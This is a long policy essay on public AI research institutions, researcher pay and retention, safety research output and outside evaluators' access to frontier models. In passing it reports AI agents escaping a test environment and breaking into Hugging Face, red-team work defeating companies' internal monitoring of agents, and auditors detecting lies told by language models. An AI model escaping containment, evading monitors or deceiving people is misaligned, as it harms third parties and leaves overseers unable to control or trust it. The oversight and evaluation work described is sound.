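RAISE has done little on AI safety so far. The working group described on its *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* page covers transparency, privacy, intellectual property and the reproducibility of AI-assisted results. These are reasonable concerns for people who use AI in research, but they are very different from testing whether a model deceives its users or could help someone build a weapon. The "Science for AI" institutes could choose to take up such questions.

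Many people at the Copenhagen conference liked the idea of RAISE but wanted it to have more money and move faster. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist who co-writes a yearly report on AI, said EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small". He had sat through three sessions on RAISE and still didn't know concretely what it was. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, complained that Horizon Europe is too rigid. Projects running at the time had fixed their plans before ChatGPT appeared and couldn't easily change them. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, has said she wants scientists to be able to change direction mid-project.

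The Commission hopes to expand RAISE under the next EU research programme, which starts in 2028. It also wants to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. Most of that money would go through ordinary grants, and the total would be less than a third of what the blueprint's laboratory would cost each year.

### No single machine to share

A critic might reasonably conclude that AI doesn't need a CERN. Particle physicists have to cooperate because no single university could build the Large Hadron Collider, and an experiment there needs thousands of people to agree on what to measure. AI researchers, by contrast, can do useful work on a handful of chips, and they disagree about which questions matter.

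Proponents answer that computing power is AI's equivalent of the collider. Juijn and colleagues argue that almost any promising method will need a lot of it to reach a competitive scale, that researchers go where they can get chips, and that a laboratory testing several approaches at once needs more chips than one that tries them one at a time. The costs are comparable. CERN estimates that its proposed next collider, in a 91-kilometre tunnel, would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs, less than the laboratory proposed in the blueprint would spend on computing.

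A CERN for AI would have to replace its main equipment much more often than CERN does. The Large Hadron Collider started in 2008 and should run into the 2040s, while Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI chips at four years. Replacing €18 billion of chips and connections every four years would cost €4.5 billion a year, about three times CERN's whole annual budget. Governments would have to keep paying at that rate or the laboratory would fall behind.

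Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, thinks the EU should make the most of EuroHPC "instead of reinventing the wheel". Koski's centre hosts one of EuroHPC's largest machines, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he also knows what it takes to run one. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the EU's existing programme caps spending at €400 million per site, enough for about 5,000 superchips, and has no research strategy of its own. They are right about training frontier models, but 5,000 superchips would support a lot of research on existing ones.

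### Companies already have the chips

A public AI laboratory would start years behind several companies with more chips and more experience. Google alone had ordered at least 400,000 GB200 superchips by 2024, twice as many as the European laboratory would buy. CERN has never had to compete with a company that had a better collider.

Juijn and colleagues accept that Europe shouldn't try to beat these companies using the companies' own methods. They want three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect because they mostly copy one another and take the easiest route to a better product. One example is a method for proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits. The best argument for a public laboratory is that a company has little reason to spend years on a method that may never produce a product.

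Petropoulos and colleagues also took encouragement from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models came close to American ones at apparently modest cost. However, the Centre for Future Generations' later *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* points out that DeepSeek still needed billion-dollar infrastructure. DeepSeek's success is therefore weak evidence that a newcomer can do without a large budget.

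DeepSeek's open models may offer a cheaper option. Juijn and colleagues accept that if open models keep up with closed ones, a public laboratory should build on them rather than duplicate the work. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, the best open models were only months behind closed ones. A European laboratory could download open models and spend its money studying them. It would learn less about how dangerous abilities emerge during training, but it could probably begin with a few thousand chips and a few hundred people.

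### Another competitor in the race

The Centre's researchers want the laboratory to eventually be able to "responsibly push the envelope" of what the most advanced AI can do. People concerned about safety should worry most about this part of the plan. If companies already cut corners because they fear falling behind, another well-funded competitor could increase the pressure on them. If the laboratory published better methods, others could use them without its safeguards. A company might also slow down if its investors lost patience, but a government that regards AI as a matter of national power may keep going.

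Much of the case for the laboratory rests on rivalry with the US and China, and Petropoulos and colleagues warn repeatedly that Europe is falling behind them. Politicians who had spent €31.5 billion to catch up would find it hard to accept a long delay while researchers checked whether a model was safe.

Proponents reply that AI companies will keep advancing whether or not Europe takes part, and that a public laboratory could set a better example. It would adopt a safety framework with stricter security and limits on release as its models became more capable, and would plan in advance for stronger oversight of the laboratory. They hope this would start "a race to the top". But they would base the framework on those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so at first the laboratory might not be much more cautious than the companies. The main difference would be that elected governments would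 decide whether to scale up a model.

A world body with a monopoly would deal with the race more directly, since nobody else could legally compete. It would need the US and China to join, give up their companies' most valuable work and accept inspections. If either refused, the monopoly would fail, and the members would have to choose between falling behind and joining the race. A monopoly would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, and outsiders would have no comparable models to check its claims against.

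Europe could avoid most of the problem by dropping the plan to build frontier models and devoting the whole laboratory to foundational research. Some of the results would still help companies make more capable systems, as interpretability research may already do. But the laboratory wouldn't have a model of its own to release, or a reason to hurry. The Centre's researchers would object that this would leave Europe dependent on American AI, which is an argument about economics and security more than safety.

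RAISE is too small to have much effect on the race. Its planned successor may include a "moonshot" on AI beyond today's language models. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's AI in science unit, said the aim was to prepare for the next kind of AI rather than "chase the train now". Such a breakthrough could still speed up companies' work, since European laboratories would presumably publish it.

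### A network on university pay

RAISE can give a researcher computing time, data and colleagues in other countries, but it can't do much about her salary. It doesn't offer a regular supplement like the one many Canada CIFAR AI Chairs receive. Because RAISE is a network spread across dozens of institutions, it also can't bring its best researchers together in one building, which Juijn and colleagues consider essential when there are so few such people.

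The Centre for Future Generations has urged the Commission to give RAISE a central hub, legal independence and competitive wages, while keeping the network for other projects. Researchers could start on rented computers before the gigafactories were ready. So far the Commission has adopted only the network. The proposed US national AI laboratory would also try to avoid official pay scales, by using a contractor.

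Its own answer to the pay gap is to train more people and make Europe more attractive to them, with easier visas, better research careers and more computing power. Some evidence suggests that many researchers don't need a company salary to stay in Europe. Juijn and colleagues report that 71% of AI researchers who went to graduate school there still work there, while just over 13% have moved to the US. These figures include people who joined European companies or the London offices of American ones, so they don't show how many stayed in public posts. Juijn and colleagues also suspect that the very best researchers leave more often.

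Unlike the blueprint's laboratory, a network can support a professor in Warsaw or Lisbon who would never move to a central hub, and she can keep training students where she is. A laboratory that hired 3,000 people at €500,000 each would take many of them from European universities, leaving fewer people to teach the next generation.

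## Whether pay, compute or freedom keeps researchers in public posts

The table compares the main public institutions. "Top pay" is the highest figure in a published salary range, except for the Canadian chairs, where it is the estimated pay of a median full professor with a supplement.

| Institution | Employer | Top pay | Compute | Job security | Freedom to publish | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
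| NAIRR | University | None from the programme | Machine time for up to twelve months | That of the university post | Must make results public | No data |
| Energy Department laboratories | Mostly contractors | $262,224 | Frontier has about 37,600 GPUs, shared with outside users | Layoffs possible when budgets fall | After a security check | About 800 a year at Los Alamos, all staff |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | University | About C$298,000 | Priority on national systems, which came up to 1¾ years late | Renewable five-year grant on top of a university post | Academic freedom | At least eight former chairholders |
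| UK AISI | Ministry | £145,000 | Priority on national supercomputers | Civil service post; ministers can change the remit | Officials decide | Several leaders, none known to have joined a frontier company |
| US federal testing centre | Government agency | About $197,000 before bonuses | Less than $6 million a year even in the $84 million plan | Up to four years, after a possible one-year trial | Model reviews stopped in June 2026 | Two directors in 2026 |
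| RAISE | Universities and institutes | The host's usual rate | Shared access to AI gigafactories planned | Depends on the host and the grant | The host's rules | Too new |

In US dollars, top pay at these institutions ranges from about $196,000 at UK AISI to $262,000 at the Berkeley laboratory, all below the $295,000 base salary in OpenAI's early-career job notice. UK AISI and the US centre have almost the same maximum pay, so the centre's small budget and citizenship rule probably explain more of the difference in their size than pay does.

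The departures column is the weakest in the table because none of the institutions publishes how many of its AI researchers leave or where they go. Most of the evidence on why researchers stay therefore has to come from studies of university researchers and of scientists in other fields.

### Who leaves, and who comes back

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, found that the loss of AI professors also affects their students. After professors left between 2004 and 2018, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors and of specialists in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. The best-fitting explanation was that the founders had learned less about AI. Start-ups are a narrow measure of education, but if they are a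 fair one, a chair that keeps a professor at a university also protects some of her students' training.

Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues measured the flows of researchers between universities and companies in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). A 2025 study involving two of them, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave. Its data cover 143,000 researchers from 2000 to 2021, according to the research inventory *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026).

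In the later study, a researcher about five years into her career and among the most cited was 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay by security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, reports the figure. The estimate comes from a statistical model and compares two very different kinds of researcher, so it doesn't mean that most highly cited young researchers leave.

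After researchers moved to companies, their papers tended to be less novel and to have less impact. This may partly reflect secrecy, because the study can assess only what companies let their staff publish. Akcigit and colleagues found that movers' patents increased, which also suggests that some of the work continues in another form.

In any one year, few academics leave. Akcigit and colleagues found that the yearly share of US academic AI researchers moving to industry rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. Among those under 40 it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. If the 2021 rate for the under-40s lasted for five years, the length of a Canadian chair, the share still in academia would be

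(1 − 0.066)⁵ ≈ 0.71.

About 29% of researchers would have left universities for industry. The rate for young professors is probably lower, because the sample includes doctoral students, who have to find a new job when they graduate. About 70% of those who left were still in industry within five years. The rest had presumably returned to a university, though some may be missing from the data.

No comparable count exists for the years since ChatGPT, only reports about individuals. In *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张雅琦 (Zhang Yaqi) summarises reporting by The Information, a technology news site, on professors who moved to industry in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures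 had risen sharply that year.

### What freedom is worth

A compensating differential is the pay a person gives up in exchange for something else in the job. Suppose a biologist turns down a $200,000 salary from a company that forbids her to publish and accepts $160,000 from one that allows it. If the jobs are otherwise the same, the freedom to publish is worth at least $40,000 a year to her.

In 2004, the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower pay for more freedom. He compared the job offers that each postdoctoral biologist had received before accepting one. His result depends on comparing offers made to the same person. The best scientists tend to get offers with both more money and more freedom, so a comparison between different people can hide the trade-off. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, chose the paper as one of two on scientists' careers for a lecture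 at MIT.

He found that the offers with more room for science paid less, even when he left out universities. Schneier and Sanders report that industry research jobs that allow publication pay roughly 20% less than similar jobs that don't.

Taking 20% off OpenAI's $295,000 leaves $236,000. A senior post at Livermore can pay that much, but the ordinary maximum at the US testing centre is $39,000 lower. If shares doubled the value of OpenAI's offer to $590,000, a 20% discount would still leave $472,000, far above anything in the table.

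*The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allowed or restricted publishing. They differed widely in how much extra pay they would need to accept the restriction, and some would have accepted it for no extra pay, so an average can also mislead an employer about the person it wants to hire. Scientists who cared more about money needed less extra pay. Those who valued publications mainly for their careers also needed less than those who wanted to advance knowledge.

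More able and better-trained scientists tended to need a larger pay premium to give up freedom. That should help public institutions, since the people they most want to keep may value freedom most, but companies also make those people the largest offers.

There are two more reasons to be careful about applying the 20% figure to AI. Frontier companies let their staff publish some work, so a researcher who joins one gives up only part of her freedom to publish. And a public post doesn't always provide that freedom. A recruit to the US testing centre, for example, would take a pay cut to join an organisation whose model reviews the administration had stopped publishing.

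### When a supplement is enough

A simple model puts the competing attractions into the same units. A researcher stays in a public post if

public pay + value of freedom + value of security + value of public compute ≥ industry pay + value of industry compute + value of industry models.

The table applies the rule to two imaginary researchers in the US. Each value is the most the researcher would pay per year to have that feature of the job. The amounts for security, compute and models are guesses, and the whole table is illustrative.

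| Thousand US dollars a year | New PhD | Senior researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Public pay | 171 | 367 |
| Freedom (20% of industry pay) | 56 | 170 |
| Security | 25 | 50 |
| Public compute | 15 | 15 |
| **Public total** | **267** | **602** |
| Industry pay | 279 | 850 |
| Industry compute | 10 | 50 |
| Industry models | 10 | 50 |
| **Industry total** | **299** | **950** |
| Shortfall of the public post | 32 | 348 |

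The new PhD would earn the median starting salary of an assistant professor, converted to twelve months. Her industry offer is 63% higher, the average premium Akcigit and colleagues found for people who moved. The senior researcher earns the 90th percentile salary for a full professor, also converted to twelve months, and has an offer at the top of Anthropic's posted range, without equity.

If each received the estimated Canadian supplement of C$46,000, or about $34,000, the new PhD would stay, because the supplement exceeds the shortfall by $2,000. The senior researcher would leave, because it covers only a tenth of the shortfall.

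The supplement is a fixed sum, so it matters less as the industry offer grows. In this model, the value of freedom rises by only $20,000 for every extra $100,000 the company offers, and the remaining $80,000 adds to the shortfall. To keep the senior researcher, the public employer would have to almost double her salary.

The result for the new PhD is sensitive to her industry offer and to how much she values publishing. If her offer were OpenAI's $295,000, the supplement would be about $11,000 too small, before counting equity. And if she were one of the scientists who would give up publishing without extra pay, the shortfall would be $88,000, far more than the supplement would cover.

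Akcigit and colleagues found that young researchers leave more often than senior ones, although the model seems to imply the reverse. The most likely reason for the difference is that few older professors get an offer of $850,000. The rule also leaves out the cost of moving house, a partner's job and attachment to students, all of which tend to grow with age. A supplement may therefore fail to keep a famous professor with a very large offer, and be unnecessary for a less famous colleague who would stay anyway.

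### Models that outsiders cannot use

A researcher who joins a frontier company can use its unreleased models. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) estimate that these are months ahead of the public ones. They also say that the median researcher at OpenAI uses AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

The table's $10,000 for industry models covers only the company's lead over public models and its larger budget for running them, because academics can use agents too. That is why it is far below the roughly $200,000 a year it would cost to hire three postdoctoral researchers at the US median salary. The value of the lead depends on the field. A few months may matter much more to someone racing to prove a theorem than to someone who studies how people use chatbots.

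A result in theoretical computer science from October 2026 shows how much the lead can matter. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow roughly with the square of the list's length. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026), two academics published a method that beats this limit, and a related one for finding the shortest routes between all points in a network.

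An internal Anthropic model had found the method. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it developed the algorithm instead. The session produced 16 million tokens of output without human input. Even at an assumed $100 per million tokens, that output would cost $1,600, which a university could easily afford, but the university didn't have the model.

Anthropic gave the two academics the algorithm in September under a confidentiality agreement. It offered to pay them and gave them access to only the public version of Claude. They added a version of the result for data structures and connected it to another known problem. Anthropic then used an internal model to check the main results with Lean, a proof-checking program. The academics kept their posts and were named on a major result, but the company chose whom to tell and when, and they had no say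 in which problems its model worked on.

Once the result was public, other researchers could build on it freely. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different algorithm that is easier to understand, with a solution about five pages long. Theorists outside the companies can therefore still make important contributions, although they may increasingly start from results that a company's model found first.

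Theorists used to need little equipment, so a company's chips gave them little reason to leave a university. If they come to need the best models as much as astronomers need telescopes, freedom and tenure will be less likely to keep them there.

UK AISI's early access to models has some of the same attraction, but it is for testing, so a mathematician presumably couldn't use it to work on her own theorems. Governments could negotiate research access as well, but the company would decide how long it lasted unless the contract or the law set the duration.

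### Matching part of industry pay

Public employers often hope that they need to match only part of what companies pay, and for many researchers they are right. UK AISI fills most of its technical posts at well below its £145,000 maximum, and more than 93% of young academics stayed out of industry in a typical year despite the pay gap. Chandar and Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, chose not to join the companies, though friends and colleagues did.

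Public institutions have to offer researchers something in return for lower pay. A university can offer tenure and the right to publish, and UK AISI can offer early access to models and influence on policy. An institution that pays two-thirds of a company salary and also restricts publication will find it much harder to persuade researchers to join or stay.

It also matters whom the public employer wants to keep. Schneier and Sanders want universities to stay out of a bidding war for stars and instead raise pay for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers while limiting it for prominent professors. The illustrative figures partly support this, since the $348,000 a year needed to keep the senior researcher would pay supplements for ten new PhDs.

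But ten new PhDs cannot replace some senior researchers. Gofman and Jin's results suggest that students suffer when a tenured professor leaves, and well-known leaders help with recruiting, as at UK AISI. A public institution might sensibly pay a few people much more if it needs them to train or attract others, but giving every professor the same raise would be a poor use of money.

Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies sometimes hire leading researchers to keep them away from rivals, according to a commentary by the International Center for Law & Economics. Such offers may not reflect the value of the researcher's work at all. The centre introduces their paper with a warning from the economist Ronald Coase that economists tend to blame monopoly for business practices they don't understand. If Wu and Qian are right, a government that valued a researcher's work as highly as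 the company did could still be outbid. It might have more success recruiting her a year later, after she has found that the company gives her little to do.

### Leave and part-time posts

If a university can't match a professor's outside offer, it can grant her leave and keep her post open. She might return with experience she couldn't have gained on campus. David Duvenaud's return to the University of Toronto from Anthropic shows that this can work.

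Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there, because it is hard to give up a company's research resources and go back to working with graduate students who have very little equipment. His prediction is gloomier than older data suggest. Some 30% of the researchers in Akcigit and colleagues' data were no longer in industry within five years, and most of those who left probably had no university post waiting for them. People on leave should return more often, unless the gap in computing resources has changed the odds since 2021.

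Whether a university should grant leave depends on how many professors would return from it and how many would stay if refused. Suppose ten professors ask for leave and three would come back. Refusing keeps more of them if four would stay, but fewer if only one would. Nobody has published these numbers for AI researchers, but universities could collect them from their personnel records.

Professors who work part-time in industry never fully leave the university, so the question of return doesn't arise. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. Industry work provided 7.6% of academic AI researchers' total earnings in the later period, up from 6.3%. The true figures are higher, because the data leave out most consulting. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* describes how some universities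 near technology companies let well-known professors spend much of their time in industry while keeping a presence on campus.

Professors interviewed by Fortune in 2025 disagreed about whether joint appointments between universities and companies were becoming rarer. One at New York University thought they were, because companies now offer researchers millions of dollars to work full-time. If that is right, joint appointments will be hardest to arrange for the researchers universities most fear losing.

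Like the Canadian chairholders' joint posts, these arrangements suit general research better than work that checks a company's claims. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, is on leave from Duke University, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. A professor on such leave still belongs to a university but studies the effects of AI for a company that sells it.

### Compute without a salary

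The idea that compute alone can keep researchers in public posts has some support. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said professors are drawn to AI companies partly by computing power, data and the prospect of valuable shares (*Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI*, The News International, 2026). Akcigit and colleagues suggest that public computing may matter as much as traditional research subsidies.

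After 2017, moves by young academics to large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, while moves to other companies stayed flat. These data can't show directly whether compute drew people away. Large companies have the most compute, but they also pay more and can offer better-known colleagues, so the same pattern would appear if researchers cared only about money.

In the illustrative model, the new PhD would stay without any supplement if better public computing were worth another $32,000 a year to her. This is plausible for someone whose experiments keep stalling because her group has only four GPUs. For the senior researcher, the computing would have to be worth another $348,000 a year.

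The Canadian chairholders' machines arrived late, which gives some reason not to rely on salary alone to keep researchers, but nobody has linked a departure to the delay.

The Energy Department's laboratories would make a better test because they have some of the world's largest public computers. Their AI staff could be compared with university researchers who have similar pay but much less computing power. If the laboratory staff stayed noticeably longer, that would be good evidence that compute helps keep researchers in public posts, though job security or a preference for government work might explain some of the difference.

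## What publicly employed researchers contribute to AI safety

Keeping a researcher in a public post helps AI safety if she does useful work there that she wouldn't have done at a company. The table gives an example of each main kind of contribution, along with what people outside the institution can check about it.

| Contribution | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Inspect, UK AISI's testing software | Anyone can run it and look for mistakes |
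| Tests of company models | UK AISI's 2025 tests for biological misuse | That it found dozens of weaknesses, but few details |
| Classified tests | The nuclear weapons experts' work on Claude | The error rates of the resulting safeguard, but not what Claude knew |
| Trained students | Canadian chairholders' doctoral students | Theses, papers and later jobs |
| Advice to government | Geoffrey Irving's check of the Seoul Commitments | The final text, but not what he changed |

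Any tally of papers will undercount the work of civil servants and laboratory staff, because the contributions that are easiest to check aren't always the most valuable. A published method may go unused, while a confidential warning could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Counting safety papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is one of the few studies to count safety papers by type of employer. It compares five large AI companies with six leading US universities and covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025.

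| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Safety share | 13.9% | 20.0% |

The counts divide credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If three of four authors work at a university and one at a company, the university gets roughly three-quarters of the credit.

The universities produced 63% of the safety papers, but the companies devoted a larger share of their published research to the subject. This counts against the claim that companies neglect safety, but safety probably makes up less of their research than of their publications, because companies choose what to publish and a safety paper usually reveals fewer trade secrets than a paper on training methods.

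The comparison has no column for governments or non-profits, so it leaves out UK AISI. It also can't isolate publicly funded work, because four of the six universities are private, though all of them rely on federal grants. "Safety and reliability" covers eight categories, from alignment to policy, and the boundaries between them affect the results. For example, some papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, were counted under alignment.

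Other counts are broader but contain less information about employers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and measures the share on safety by year and venue. A report that UK AISI publishes only on its own website wouldn't be in that sample. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) would be more likely to include it, because it adds papers from 35 chosen laboratories, including UK AISI, to an existing collection. But a count built from a list of laboratories can miss papers by a professor whose group isn't on the list.

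None of these studies sorts safety research by who paid for it, so the publicly funded share is unknown. Someone could start by sorting the conference papers by the grants their authors acknowledge.

### No stake in the product

Researchers at a frontier company usually own shares in it, so they stand to lose money if they find its model unsafe to release. A tester at the US federal centre has to sell such shares, and a professor doesn't have to own any.

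But a researcher can be independent of a company without working for a government. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told Curi (*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, 2026) that it takes no funding from frontier companies. It has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

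Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditing standards would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

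Public institutes recruit from the same small field, so their staff have similar friendships. A government can set stricter rules on shareholdings and provide a budget that doesn't depend on companies or donors, but it has its own commercial and military interests in AI.

### Freedom to publish bad news

UK AISI publicised misbehaviour by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in August 2026, which shows that a government tester can release results companies won't like. Its American counterpart had stopped publishing model reviews two months earlier. Both employ civil servants, so the difference lies in what each government allows them to publish.

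METR's terms with Anthropic restrict it in another way, by limiting what evidence it can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive private information about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

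A professor who studies an open-weight model can publish without anyone's approval, but she can't see what a company is about to release. UK AISI, METR and the weapons laboratories have much more access, but they can publish much less of what they learn. Public employment doesn't remove this trade-off, though a government could reduce it by negotiating better publication terms than a small non-profit can get.

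### Work that companies leave undone

Public money can pay for research that no company expects to profit from. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* gives this argument some support. It found that AI companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment, testing and evaluation, with much less on policy or on risks that appear after release. The companies had published little on the safety of AI agents by March 2025. That gap has probably narrowed, since METR has tested the systems that both Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

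Some publicly supported researchers, such as David Duvenaud, work on neglected questions in AI safety, but the holder of a Canadian research chair is equally free to study gravitational waves. Letting researchers choose their subjects helps safety only as much as they care about it, so a government that wants a particular question answered usually has to fund work on that question specifically.

Governments also need advisers who understand the technology. They can consult outsiders, as the US Senate did in September 2026, when METR's president gave written testimony on incidents involving AI agents. But a hearing lasts a few hours, while an official can help write a rule and answer questions about it for months.

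### When the government changes its mind

The same closeness to government lets ministers redirect the work. In Washington, the commerce secretary invited the White House's science director and national cyber director to co-manage the testing centre about six months before three of its senior staff were due to transfer. According to Reuters, those staff will report to the same two directors. ABC News reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing, so legislators didn't know what its testers were finding.

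This objection is much weaker for professors. NSF dropped the word "safety" from the NAIRR's priorities, which may make it harder for a safety researcher to get computing time, but NSF can't order her to study something else. A civil servant can only argue or leave if she disagrees with a new remit, as anyone at UK AISI who wanted to study bias might have in 2025.

### What an outside researcher needs to see

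People outside a company usually know less about its newest models than its staff do. How much this matters depends on the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access.

| Access | What it includes | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending requests to a model and reading its answers | Any customer, within the company's terms |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Some customers and invited evaluators |
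| White-box | The model's weights, design and internal activity | Anyone, for open-weight models; mainly company staff, for closed ones |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data and the company's own test results | Company staff and a few invited evaluators |

Evaluators also need enough time, and they need to see models before release, while a bad result can still change the company's plans. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests white-box access for models that are a big step up in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the result.

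However, more access isn't always worth the effort of getting it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how far it could see into a model and how many queries it could make, then measured its accuracy on three tasks.

The auditor's first task was to estimate whether a simple classifier treated two groups differently. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside the model. The second task was to spot when a developer had replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input, and seeing inside the model was decisive. The third was to detect lies by four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. Seeing a first layer of internal activity made the main difference, while more queries and a larger auditor helped modestly.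 More access didn't always improve the auditor's results on new kinds of lies.

An outsider who wants to measure bias can make up for poor access by asking more questions. This is harder if the company might be tampering with the evidence. The auditors for the lie-detection task had at most 30,000 parameters, and eight A100 chips can run a language model of the size they examined. For this kind of work on a closed model, a university group is more likely to lack permission than computing power. The experiments used small classifiers and open models, so the results may not fully apply to GPT-6 or Claude.

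Researchers without a contract also need legal protection. Companies' terms of use generally forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but many safety tests consist of such attempts. A professor who runs one could lose her account or face a legal claim. A promise by companies not to punish good-faith research, known as a safe harbour, would remove most of that risk.

A public laboratory could have full access to frontier models by training its own, at the risk of adding to the race between companies.

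### What companies and laws grant

Outside researchers' access to closed models still depends mostly on the company that owns them. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything that wasn't public.

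California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. It covers only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. This definition excludes much of what safety researchers would like to study, such as near misses during tests, which can reveal a problem before it hurts anyone.

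The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the Seoul Commitments both provide for external evaluation, but signing is voluntary. UK AISI has no legal right to test a model. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the text of its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators more access since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six people and that the company can't veto their conclusions. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

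According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, shortly after promising them editorial independence. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic keeps the right to approve reports by firms it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI says it removes only secret details and lets reviewers say when the cuts are large. Trade secrets are a legitimate concern, but an evaluator often can't explain a model's behaviour without details of how the company trained it.

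All of this helps only the evaluators a company has chosen. A professor with a grant and an idea for a test still has only black-box access, and the US companies' new pledges offer no safe harbour. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set conditions for embedding evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

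### Would she do more good inside?

A safety researcher at Anthropic may be able to change how the company trains Claude, while an outsider has to persuade someone who can. But some evidence suggests that outsiders find things insiders miss. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. These visits needed the companies' consent, and a permanent employee might have done more to fix the problems, but the visitors found weaknesses that the companies' own teams had presumably been looking for too.

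A researcher's contribution also depends on who would do the job in her place. A frontier company that offers $300,000 or more can probably find another good candidate. The US centre had 20 to 30 staff in March, so one recruit would add 3% to 5% to its workforce, and federal pay may not attract anyone else as good. This favours public employment for a typical researcher, but less so for someone with unusual influence over a company's decisions, although nobody has measured either effect.

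### How much of the money goes to safety

None of the six public programmes publishes a breakdown of its spending on AI safety. The estimates below are rough.

| Programme | Share for AI safety | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | At most about 17% | One of six priorities includes security and trust |
| Genesis Mission at the Energy Department | Probably a few per cent at most | None of its 26 challenges is mainly about AI safety |
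| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Unknown | The government's survey had no category for safety |
| UK AISI | Nearly all | Testing and safety research are its main purpose |
| US federal testing centre | About 74% | The Institute for Progress's estimate of what its tasks would cost |
| RAISE pilot | At most about 16% | The probable budget for research on AI itself |

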